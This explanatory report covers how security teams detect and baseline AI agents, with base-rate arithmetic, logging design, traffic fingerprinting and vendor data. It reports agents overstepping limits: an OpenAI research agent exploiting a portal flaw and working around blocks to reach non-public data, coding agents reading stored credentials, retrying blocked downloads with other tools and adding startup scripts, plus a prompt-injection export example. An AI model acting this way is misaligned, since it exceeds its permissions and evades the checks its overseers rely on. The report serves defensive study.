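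Okta was also a target, but the thief got nothing. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the stolen token failed because the company had restricted its Salesforce system to approved network addresses. Okta found the attempts afterwards, when news of the thefts led it to review its logs, so access control prevented the theft rather than anomaly detection. Okta sells identity products and has a commercial interest in this account, but the restriction it describes is a general Salesforce feature.

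Okta's security chief calls the method laborious to set up, and Okta says many software providers don't offer it. It also would not have stopped the support agent, whose requests all come from an approved server.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that, starting in late October 2025, attackers similarly stole valid tokens from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce, and used them against an undisclosed number of Salesforce customers.

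### Alerts closer to the data

Some products also monitor what an account does after sign-in. Salesforce's event monitoring logs activity inside Salesforce and can flag unusual API use, and Microsoft's cloud-app policies can react to large downloads. If these products cover an agent's account, a bulk read may trigger an alert.

Salesforce's logs do at least cover such accounts. Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to search the Event Monitoring logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the account the integration used, and pointed to log entries that record the queries themselves. Cloudflare could time the theft to the second from its logs, even though the thief had deleted the job.

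But investigators read these records after the theft. To get an alert in time, a company needs to collect the logs, send them to its detection software and apply a rule that includes the integration's account. Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for large exports, and warns that logs of traffic between two outside services can be difficult to capture.

It is less clear how well Microsoft's products cover agents. Their file-access detection for SharePoint and OneDrive shows that an identity product can count reads, but it covers documents, and the support agent reads rows from a customer database. Whether a cloud-app policy on downloads applies to an agent's own identity may depend on how the agent connects and which accounts the policy includes. A company could check by having a test agent read many dummy records.

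A more pessimistic article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, claims that cloud access security brokers, products that companies use to supervise cloud services, concentrate on network traffic and do not detect misuse of tokens between linked services. The article offers no measurements to support this opinion, but the weakness is plausible because a request sent directly from Drift's servers to Salesforce's never crosses the customer's own network.

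Identity alerts built for people miss a bulk record read if they work only from sign-in and directory records. Products that also take in data-access logs may detect one if their volume rules include software accounts.

### An intrusion without a sign-in

In June 2026 an AI agent got into a system without signing in. OpenAI had asked one of its internal agents to research public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that early on 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". It read internal program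 files and settings, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian defence minister says the portal held only aggregated statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent broke in through a software flaw, which gives sign-in alerts even less data than a permitted read of a customer table would. It had no account on the portal, so there was no sign-in to score and no history to compare it with. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent met blocks and found a way around them. A web server may have logged those refusals, but an alert that counts failures per account would have had no account to count them under.

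Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the access quickly. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it on 11 August, 53 days after it happened. OpenAI was reviewing past activity by its models, and Information Age says the review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. The government learned of the intrusion from an email that OpenAI sent to a public tip-off address on 10 September, and staff first saw the email about 36 hours later.

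Albanese said the official inquiry would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. In November the government published 18 recommendations but not the findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks such incidents. The article cites the Guardian for this point. Without the findings, the public still has no explanation of what the portal's monitoring covered.

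TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports a related incident, closer to the problem of valid credentials, in which OpenAI's agents also found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in the state of Victoria and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey statistics.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. According to Infobae, he said this led to faster reporting of another improper access, with the report reaching the New South Wales state government within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of its system, and it doesn't cover false alarms.

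### How many companies have baselines for agents?

A survey published by the security vendor Abnormal AI in November 2026 gives a rough idea of how many companies have baselines for agents. It covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that 76.2% said their organisation maintained baselines for user sign-ins and authentication. Roughly half said it did so for AI agents, and the share was about the same for service accounts and for API integrations, which would include Drift's connection to Salesforce.

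Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if companies believe they have a gap to fill. The respondents were describing their own organisations, and nobody appears to have checked their answers. A baseline for agents could also mean many things, so a company that counts its agents' sign-ins could truthfully say it has one and still miss a bulk read.

About 72% of respondents said their organisation was better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. If only about half have baselines for agents, at least a fifth of all respondents must have claimed this advantage despite lacking them. They may have been thinking of batch jobs, which are much easier to predict than agents, or of fixed rules that need no baseline.

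Nearly half of respondents rated their organisation as not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agent behaviour, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. IT Brew reported that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for an agent. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, attributed this partly to companies not knowing which agents they have, and said that current detection tools "lean more toward human behavior".

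Even if a baseline catches a bulk read, the response may be slow. Just over half of the respondents said their organisation typically needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish investigating and repairing it. The support agent could read its whole customer table six times in that time.

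## Why do harmless agents set off security alarms?

Security software can also mistakenly raise alerts on agents doing ordinary work. The best evidence comes from employees' computers, where coding agents run. Endpoint detection software monitors the programs on a laptop or server. Its behavioural rules describe things that intruders typically do, such as collecting saved passwords or setting a program to start when the computer does. These rules work well as long as ordinary programs rarely do the same things, but coding agents do them fairly often.

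### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026. Sophos, a security vendor, looked at which of its rules fired on customers' Windows computers because of coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, or programs these agents had started. Some rules block an action, while others only record it.

| Activity | Share of blocking hits | Share of record-only hits |
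|---|---|---|
| Reaching stored credentials | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Running code in ways attackers often do | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evading detection | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Communicating in ways that resemble an attacker's remote control | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

Sophos counted machines rather than events, so an agent that repeats one action a thousand times does not distort the shares.

The most common credential rule, which fires when a program decrypts credentials saved by a web browser, made up 42.6% of its group. One cause was GStack, a popular pack of extra skills for coding agents, which decrypts browser data so that the agent can operate a browser for its user. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to fire. In another case, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the credentials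 stored by Windows. The user had started Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests.

Sophos wrote another rule more than five years ago to catch attackers who disguise their commands by formatting text in a particular way. Agents now format some of their commands similarly, and Sophos has since narrowed the rule.

On one machine, Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website. It used a built-in Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and a rule blocked it. One second later it tried again with a different destination for the file. About ten minutes after that it tried several more variations, then switched to a second built-in tool, which another rule blocked. Sophos points out that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

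An agent's persistence after being blocked is useful to the people who run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting in which software, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. When the software blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. A detector that records only the block and the next attempt may be unable to distinguish a safer method from an attempt to get around the block. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, an executive at the security company AttackIQ says that an attacker working through an agent might behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He recommends checking what happened before and after the attempt.

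### Why these shares are not a false-positive rate

Sophos's percentages describe how the hits were distributed, so they can't be used to work out how often a harmless agent triggers a rule. If 10,000 machines ran coding agents, the shares could be the same whether rules fired on 50 of them or on 5,000. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless sessions in which no rule fired, and a judgment of whether each hit was harmless. Some hits are hard to judge. Cursor, for example, tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos couldn't confirm what the script was for.

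The Hacker News (2026) describes the data as a narrow view of one vendor's customers. Sophos also calls it a first pass and says the change in normal activity is "not large yet".

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives figures closer to a measure of precision. Fishbein writes for Intezer, which sells software that investigates alerts. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million customer alerts, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools or agents. It classed 94.1% of these as noise, meaning legitimate activity that tripped a rule older than AI agents. It classed another 5.8% as real security risks without an attack, and 0.02% as real attacks.

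That last share is only about 15 alerts. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from an organisation's own agent.

Severity labels were not much help either. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts rated "critical", because a developer's coding agent was setting up its working environment. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off ransomware alerts at several companies.

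Intezer benefits if companies believe they have too many alerts to investigate by hand, and it sorted the alerts itself. Its sample also leaves out any attack that triggered no alert. Even so, the figures support Sophos's examples. The problem is also growing, with AI-related alerts up 685% between February and June 2026.

### Exempt the agent or keep the rule?

One response is to stop the rules from firing on known agents. Fishbein argues that adjusting the noisiest old rules is the most valuable thing most security teams can do, ahead of writing new ones. Analysts have limited time, and investigating an installer leaves them less of it for real exposures.

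An exemption can be fairly narrow. According to The Hacker News's summary of Sophos's advice, a company can limit the exemption to a particular agent and the programs it starts, to the agent's working folder, or to downloads from sites with a good reputation. The last option would have let Codex fetch its Python installer.

A rule may be worth keeping because some actions are dangerous whoever takes them. Fishbein describes an agent that needed one token and, to get it, copied all the secrets in a Mac's password store into a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but for a while any program able to read that file could have taken every secret in it.

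Elastic, another security vendor, describes a Mac on which programs running under Claude Code opened a tunnel from the internet to the computer and installed a component that starts automatically. Its research group, Elastic Security Labs, argues that endpoint software should treat such activity as high severity even when it looks like careless administration rather than malware.

A detection rule published by Elastic (2026) raises a second alert, with critical severity, when Elastic's software has already raised one on an AI coding tool or on a program that such a tool started directly. Elastic reasons that the activity may come from prompt injection, a malicious skill or a compromised software supplier. This is nearly the opposite of Fishbein's advice. If her proportions also hold for Elastic's customers, most of these critical alerts will be about harmless activity.

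A blanket exemption for an agent is much riskier than a narrow one. In an indirect prompt injection against Claude Code, for example, the harmful actions come from the same trusted program as the harmless ones, so the exemption covers both. An attacker who gets into the computer could also run the exempt agent to avoid setting off alarms. Fishbein found that agents running without permission prompts were both the largest source of false alarms and the main security risk in her data. Exempting them would remove a lot of false alarms but also hide the sessions that most need investigating.

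An exemption also requires a reliable way to recognise the agent, which behaviour alone may not provide. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested two rules for identifying agents by their behaviour. Both flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that behaves like an agent but connects to a non-AI service. This was a small test on one workstation, but it shows how a rule that exempts agents by behaviour could exempt other software too.

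Sophos compromises by adjusting the rules about running code and keeping the ones about credentials. This seems sensible, although credential access accounted for the largest group of blocking hits, so many of the alerts would remain. A company can reduce those by changing what the agent can do. It can disable the mode that skips permission prompts, or follow Fishbein's suggestion to run agents in an isolated environment, away from credentials they don't need.

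Agents that work with company data pose the same dilemma. Sharad warns that judging them by human standards may produce a large number of false positives, while treating them as ordinary automation may cause defenders to miss anomalies.

### The base-rate problem

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain why a detector with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

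The base rate is the share of cases that are real, here one in 10,000. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring this rate when judging what a positive result means.

Suppose a large company's agents run 200,000 sessions a day, of which 2 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Its precision is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. Here b is 2 / 200,000, or 0.00001, d is 0.9 and f is 0.001.

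On an average day the detector raises 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alarms and 199,998 × 0.001, or about 200, false ones. Its precision is 1.8 / 201.8, or about 0.9%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs about 34 hours of work a day to find fewer than two harmful sessions.

| Detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% of harmless sessions | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
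| Catches 100%, flags 0.1% | 2 | 200 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.01% | 1.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.0009% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

Cutting this detector's false-positive rate by 90% would improve its precision about ninefold, while catching every harmful session would barely improve it. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

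Axelsson reached a similar result for a small office network with a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that each affected ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were part of an intrusion. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught only 70% would still reach 58%.

He suggested that people would stop taking alerts seriously if half were false, and thought their real tolerance was even lower. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. In the few published tests he could compare, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than the limit he proposed. Those tests are more than 25 years old and don't show how well current products perform.

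### When false alarms matter less

The calculation assumes that one detector makes one decision about each session. Combining detectors can change the result dramatically.

Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates and investigates only the sessions that both flag. If their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag one harmless session in a million, or 0.2 a day. They catch 81% of harmful sessions, or 1.62 a day, and their precision rises to 89%.

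But detectors often make the same mistakes. If the second detector also flags a tenth of the harmless sessions that the first one flags, 20 false alarms a day remain and the precision is only 7.5%. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that false positives from different detectors often had similar causes, including access to credentials and settings files. Those detectors check shared agent skills rather than live traffic, but a harmless agent that reads stored passwords could plausibly set off several detectors at once.

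A second check can still help a lot. According to Anthropic figures reported by gu-log (2026), the first stage of Claude Code's automatic check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full process wrongly flagged 0.4%. The 0.4% rate is per action, so if a session has 20 tool calls and the errors are independent, about 7.7% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false flag. This may be acceptable when the agent can find another way to continue, but analysts in the example company would receive about 15,400 false alarms a day.

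The base rate matters just as much. If 200 of the company's 200,000 daily sessions were harmful instead of 2, the original detector would raise 180 true alarms and 200 false ones, a precision of 47%. Axelsson thought a base rate high enough to change his conclusion would mean the organisation already had a serious problem. But the rate also depends on what a company counts as harmful. Only 0.02% of the AI-related alerts in Fishbein's data were attacks, but if unsafe use also counts, about 5.8% of the alerts pointed to real problems.

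There are few good public figures on the base rate for agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If each run counts as one conversation, there was at most about one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 runs. At that rate, the example company would get no more than 20 a day. This suggests that a detector can raise few alerts across a huge amount of agent traffic, but the figures don't show how many harmful runs the monitor missed.

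A defender can also delay the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. Waiting lets an analyst gather more evidence, but a harmful session can continue in the meantime.

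## How can a defender tell which traffic comes from an agent?

A company can give agents their own baselines, rules and exemptions only if it knows which events come from agents. It can make its systems record which events come from the agents it runs. For agents that outsiders run, or that employees run without telling anyone, it has to rely on a signature or on patterns in the traffic.

### The missing fields

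Suppose a company's customer database wrote these two log lines a week apart:

```
2026-10-12 14:05  user=k.hansen  action=export  object=customers  result=allowed
2026-10-19 14:05  user=k.hansen  action=export  object=customers  result=allowed
```

On the 12th, Hansen, a support manager, exported some customer records for a mailing. On the 19th, she asked an agent to summarise her unread email. One of the emails contained a hidden instruction, and the agent exported the records under her name. The two log entries are identical apart from the date, and an analyst who remembers the mailing might close the second alert within a minute.

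A fuller log would have these fields:

| Field | 12 October | 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Person | K. Hansen | K. Hansen |
| Agent | None | Email assistant |
| Session | Hansen's browser session | Email assistant's session 4471 |
| Tool called | Export button in the customer application | `export_customers` |
| Object read | Customer table | Customer table |
| Rows returned | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Task that started the work | None recorded | "Summarise my unread email" |

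A defender can use the agent field to tell the two exports apart. The second looks wrong because its task field says the agent was summarising an inbox, which doesn't require the customer table. The session field lets a defender add up an agent's many small reads, and the row count shows the size of a single large read.

No single system has all this information. The sign-in system records the person and the agent, the database records the object and the rows, and the software that runs the agent records the tool and the task. The company therefore needs a shared identifier to join these records. It should take the row count from the database rather than from the agent, since an agent following a planted instruction may misreport its work.

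### Both names in one token

The agent field is only useful if each agent has its own identity. Five agents that share a service account look like one account with erratic behaviour. Separate identities also let an administrator shut off one agent without stopping the other four. But an agent's identity doesn't show who gave it the task, and a shared research agent might work for 300 employees.

With delegated access, one token can name both the user and the agent. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, describes how to issue such a token. Hansen signs in and receives a token, which the email assistant sends to the sign-in system with proof of its own identity. The system returns a new token that lists Hansen as the "subject" and the assistant as the "actor". The database can then check Hansen's permissions and log both names. The standard also allows impersonation, in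 which the new token contains only Hansen's name and the database can't detect that an agent is involved.

Even when a token names both the user and the agent, an application built for people may log only the subject. A thief using a stolen token also appears in the log under the owner's name, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for following a request through several programs, can connect the remaining fields. It records each model call, tool call or database query as a "span" with its own identifier, the identifier of the span that caused it, and an identifier for the whole trace. Programs pass these identifiers along with their requests, so if the database logs them, an analyst can trace a query back to the model call that led to it. If the support agent fetched all 48,000 customer records in 240 pages, the 240 fetches could share one trace identifier.

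Engineers mostly use such traces to find slow or failing steps, so the traces may lack what a defender needs. Engineers often keep only a sample to save storage, and if they keep one trace in a hundred at random, they will probably lose the one session that the defender needs. They may also leave out the text of prompts and results because it can contain personal data, but a planted instruction would be in that text. Trace identifiers don't prove identity, because any program can copy or invent one.

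### Short-lived agents and chains of agents

Some agents exist for only a few minutes. A main agent may start several helpers, give each a part of the job and delete them when they finish. If every helper gets a new identity, none lasts long enough for a defender to establish a baseline.

The log then needs two agent fields, one for the kind of agent and one for the particular copy. The company can build its baseline on the kind, which stays the same, and use the copy's identifier to investigate an incident. It also has to keep a register of deleted copies, or an analyst may find an identifier in last month's log that can no longer be traced to an agent.

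Helpers can also hide how much data an agent reads. If a main agent starts 160 helpers and each reads 300 customer records, a log that treats the helpers as unrelated shows 160 small reads. Adding up the reads under the session that started the helpers shows that the agent read all 48,000 records in the table.

Agents can also call other agents. For example, Hansen asks a planning agent for a report, the planning agent asks a research agent for figures, and the research agent asks a database agent to run a query. The database deals only with the last agent. The token-exchange standard lets a token list the earlier agents, each nested inside the next, but they are included for information. Only the token's subject and the latest agent may affect the access decision. The full list is therefore more useful to a detector than to an access-control system.

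One agent in the middle can break this chain. If the research agent calls the database agent with its own fixed key instead of exchanging the token it received, the record won't show Hansen or the planning agent. The trace can also break when one agent leaves a request in a queue and another picks it up later, unless the queue stores the trace identifier with the request.

### Signed web requests

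A website has much less information about its visitors than a company has about its own agents. Web Bot Auth is an emerging way for agents to identify themselves to websites by cryptographically signing parts of their web requests (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026, *FP-Agent*).

The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Any program can claim to be a particular agent, but it can't produce a valid signature without that agent's private key. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent identifies itself with two signature fields in its requests.

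Request signatures only identify agents whose operators choose to sign. Wang and colleagues studied seven browsing agents (agents that operate a web browser) and list four that don't sign: Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. Operators that do sign can still leave some requests unsigned. An unsigned request could therefore come from a person, a simple script or an agent.

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to a test website. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. Operators have a reason not to sign their agents' requests if websites mostly block the agents that identify themselves.

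A valid signature also doesn't show that a language model took part. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) point out that a script could use an authenticated agent identity. They propose that a website give the visitor a generated report of about 820 words and ask a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. An agent uses 1,647 tokens of text on average to take the test. Passing shows only that a model answered the question, and a script could carry out the rest of the visit.

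### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Employees may also run agents that their company hasn't approved. The company may have no logs from these agents, but their traffic can still cross its network. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not the size, direction, timing or destination of its packets. A connection to a model provider is a useful hint that an agent is running, but an employee using an ordinary chatbot connects to the same providers.

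In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents built for particular tasks. They divided each recording into short time slices and counted the packets and bytes in each slice. Different activities produced different patterns. For instance, when an agent made an image, it sent a text description, paused, then sent a large burst of data.

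A neural network trained on these counts identified the right agent 86.7% of the time and the right activity, from five options, 94.1% of the time. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of true cases found. The median F1 for the 50 agents was above 0.85 when the test contained only those agents, and above 0.80 when it also contained agents missing from the training data. The method can therefore pick out an agent it was trained on when new agents are also present, but it may not recognise a new agent as an agent at all.

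In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what a defender can learn about an agent's work from its packets. Their dataset, from October 2026, contains 3,114 runs of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked on 20 tasks, such as repairing software, answering questions from scientific papers, and attacking a deliberately vulnerable web shop. The researchers recorded the packets and the agents' session logs on the same clock so they could label each stretch of traffic with what the agent was doing. They then tested existing traffic analysis methods with network addresses hidden.

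| Question | Methods tested | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the run malicious? | 13 | 90.4% | 98.1% |
| Which of five kinds of work is it? | 13 | 43.1% | 72.7% |
| Which of 47 kinds of step is the agent taking? | 8 | 35.5% | 46.2% |

The first row greatly overstates how well the methods work, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious. A program that called every run harmless would also score 90.4%. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless runs. At that rate, the example company with 200,000 agent sessions a day would get about 2,100 false alarms daily.

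Results also depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on the web shop, where attacks produce distinctive traffic such as scanning. They caught none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment. Writing malicious code looks much like writing any other code. Similarly, when Claude Code searches the web, its model provider carries out the search, so most of the traffic a defender sees is between the agent and the provider.

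All the traffic in *ANT* comes from agents, so it can't show whether a defender could separate agents from people. Li and colleagues also split the runs at random within each task, which means the test runs came from the same agents and models as the training runs. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well the methods would work on a new agent or model.

### People and agents on a website

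Website owners can also record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Wang and colleagues built a test website where 56 students and seven agents booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. Three agents averaged 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, typing far faster and more evenly than any student. Others pasted their text or filled in the field directly. The students moved the pointer continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked.

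These differences are large, but a detector has to be built to look for them. Older detectors sort visitors into people and bots, with no category for agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained several such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. One detector labelled 39.1% of the sessions human, and another labelled 34.5% human. Only one caught every session, and the researchers consider its method brittle. When they added "agent" as a third category, the detectors recognised every agent session. However, the people in the data were solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while Claude was doing tasks such as filling in forms and reading pages, which may have made Claude easier to recognise.

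Timing between requests seems less dependable than mouse and keyboard behaviour. In a shopping test by Xu and Li, the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for scripts. Xu and Li still call timing unreliable because anyone running a program can easily change it.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agents with 30 people and found that network details alone often weren't enough to identify an agent. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set up their connections in almost the same way, and a classifier using connection settings or request headers never identified Google's correctly. Typing and mouse behaviour distinguished all three, but this evidence takes time to collect. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score was only a little above 0.6, even with all the evidence combined.

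Agents on a user's own computer are harder to recognise from the network than agents in a data centre. Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents often had the same connection fingerprint as an ordinary browser on the same kind of machine. Sorting visits by tool was 80.6% accurate using network addresses and connection settings. Adding browser details, such as screen size and the number of processor cores, raised accuracy to 99.3%.

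### New agents and new versions

The website studies report excellent results for agents that the classifier has already met. Few of them test anything less familiar.

| Study | People and agents | Result in familiar conditions | Result in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56 people, 7 agents | F1 above 0.99 | On a new task, F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 from behaviour alone, and 0.93 to 0.97 with browser details added |
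| Xu and Li | 12 people, 3 agents | Not reported separately | On new tasks and people, 95.8% average accuracy |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 people, 6 agents | 100% accuracy | No test on later versions |
| Fayolle and colleagues | The researchers' own browsers, 6 agents | 99.3% accuracy | No test on new agents |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Recorded mouse data from people, 1 agent | F1 of 1.00 for the agent | No test on a second agent |

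The browser details that helped Wang and colleagues with new tasks may not help with new devices. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reanalysed the same data using browser and header details. When the test used devices missing from the training data, the score fell from 0.980 to 0.618, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All seven agents had run on seven devices, so a classifier could do well by recognising the devices.

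Changing an agent's language model doesn't necessarily change its fingerprint. Choudhary and colleagues traced their signal to Playwright, the software that operated the browser for Claude. Playwright clicks without producing the small pointer movements that a physical mouse sends. Those movements would probably also be missing if a different model used Playwright. A new version of Playwright could add them even if the model stayed the same.

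Agents change quickly. Fayolle and colleagues saw noticeable changes in several tools within four months. In a test that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, ChatGPT's agent pasted its text, but in one that Kang and colleagues published in June, it typed character by character. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, but a rule that identifies agents by pasting would have worked only in the first test. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to need regular updates as new models come out.

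### What an eavesdropper can learn

An outsider can use the signals that help a defender find agents to learn what people use those agents for. An internet provider or the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi can record packet sizes and times without breaking any encryption. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a privacy attack for this reason. If someone regularly uses an agent to diagnose diseases, for example, an eavesdropper might guess that the person is a doctor, though the same traffic could come from someone who is ill.

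The researchers tested this by guessing users' occupations from the agents they used. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a guess as correct if the right group was among their top three. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially relevant, they were right 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% when they included all 923 occupations in their data. For 49 real people, they worked from the agents each person preferred and were right 69.1% of the time. Picking three of the 12 groups at random would be right 25% of the time if the groups were equally large.

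Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use methods like theirs to infer private activities, but argue that researchers still need to study them to understand the exposure and develop defences. However, a defence that disguises packet sizes and timing would hide the patterns from both eavesdroppers and the company's security team.

Recording mouse and keyboard behaviour on a website creates a similar privacy problem, because the website has to record people to find the agents among them. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which people lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session.

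A company can avoid fingerprinting its own agents by keeping complete logs of them. But the logs can be even more revealing than fingerprinting, since the task field might contain an employee's request for help with a letter to her doctor. The company could store the task text separately and open it only during an investigation, while its detectors use the other six fields.

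## What should an agent's baseline measure?

Once a company's logs record which agent did what, it has to decide which numbers in them to use as a baseline. The best-documented example from a large live system is Salesforce's detector for Agentforce, its platform where customers build their own AI agents.

### Salesforce's detector for Agentforce

Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), security data scientists at Salesforce, described the detector in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at a security conference in March. They reported that Agentforce handles about 1.8 million prompts a day and that the detector raises fewer than 30 alerts a day. Most of the public detail is second-hand, because the fullest written account is a third party's summary of the transcript, which has the same title.

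The Salesforce team monitors 55,000 customer organisations, with more than 12,000 agents active on a given day. Each organisation builds agents for its own purposes, so the team can't define normal behaviour in advance. It also can't read the prompts, because they are customers' data. The detector therefore uses records of what agents do, such as their tool calls and database queries. The team would need these records even if it could read the prompts, because a harmless-looking prompt can lead an agent to open data it shouldn't.

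The detector scores each session against three baselines, for the user, the agent and the organisation. Suppose an accountant asks an agent for far more invoices than she has ever requested. The session is unusual for her, but ordinary for the agent if her colleagues make similar requests every day. It may also be ordinary for the organisation at the end of a quarter. Combining the three scores should keep this session from raising an alert.

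According to the summary, three departures at once are much less likely to happen by chance than one. But the benefit of combining detectors shrinks when their errors overlap, and a large, legitimate request could easily look unusual on all three baselines. The combination probably removes some false alarms, but Salesforce hasn't published how many.

The features, which are the quantities the detector measures, cover how much data an agent reads and how sensitive it is:

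| Breadth of access | Sensitivity of access |
|---|---|
| Number of database calls in a session | How rarely agents read a particular column |
| Share of the available data that the session reads | Whether the column is marked as personal data |
| | Whether this agent has read the column before |

The detector updates its profiles daily and scores each session by how many standard deviations it is from normal. The team expects many unreliable alerts during about the first 14 days for each agent. The speakers advised security teams to plan for this warm-up period, because analysts who get many false alarms on the first day may stop trusting the detector.

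The team chose a simple scoring method, though a more complex one might be more accurate. A second language model receives the measurements behind each alert and writes a plain-English explanation of what was unusual, a task that is easier when the score is just a distance from normal. In March, the detector scored sessions in batches, 12 to 24 hours after they happened.

### One alert per 60,000 prompts

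Thirty alerts from 1.8 million prompts is one alert per 60,000 prompts. This rate measures the analysts' workload, not the detector's accuracy, since a detector that never raised an alert would have an even lower rate.

Salesforce has not published how many alerts were real problems or how many harmful sessions the detector missed, so outsiders can't work out its accuracy. In March, the team was still working out how to record whether past alerts had been correct. The speakers recommended adjusting features and detection rules until the detector produces the desired number of alerts, so the figure of 30 may partly reflect how many alerts the analysts could handle.

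The alert count limits the number of false alarms. Even if every alert is false, there are fewer than 30 a day among 12,000 active agents, or about one for every 400 agents, which is a manageable number to review. But the alert count doesn't show how many harmful sessions the detector misses. If each alert concerns one session, the detector would miss at least 70 of 100 harmful sessions in a day, but it might catch both if there were only two.

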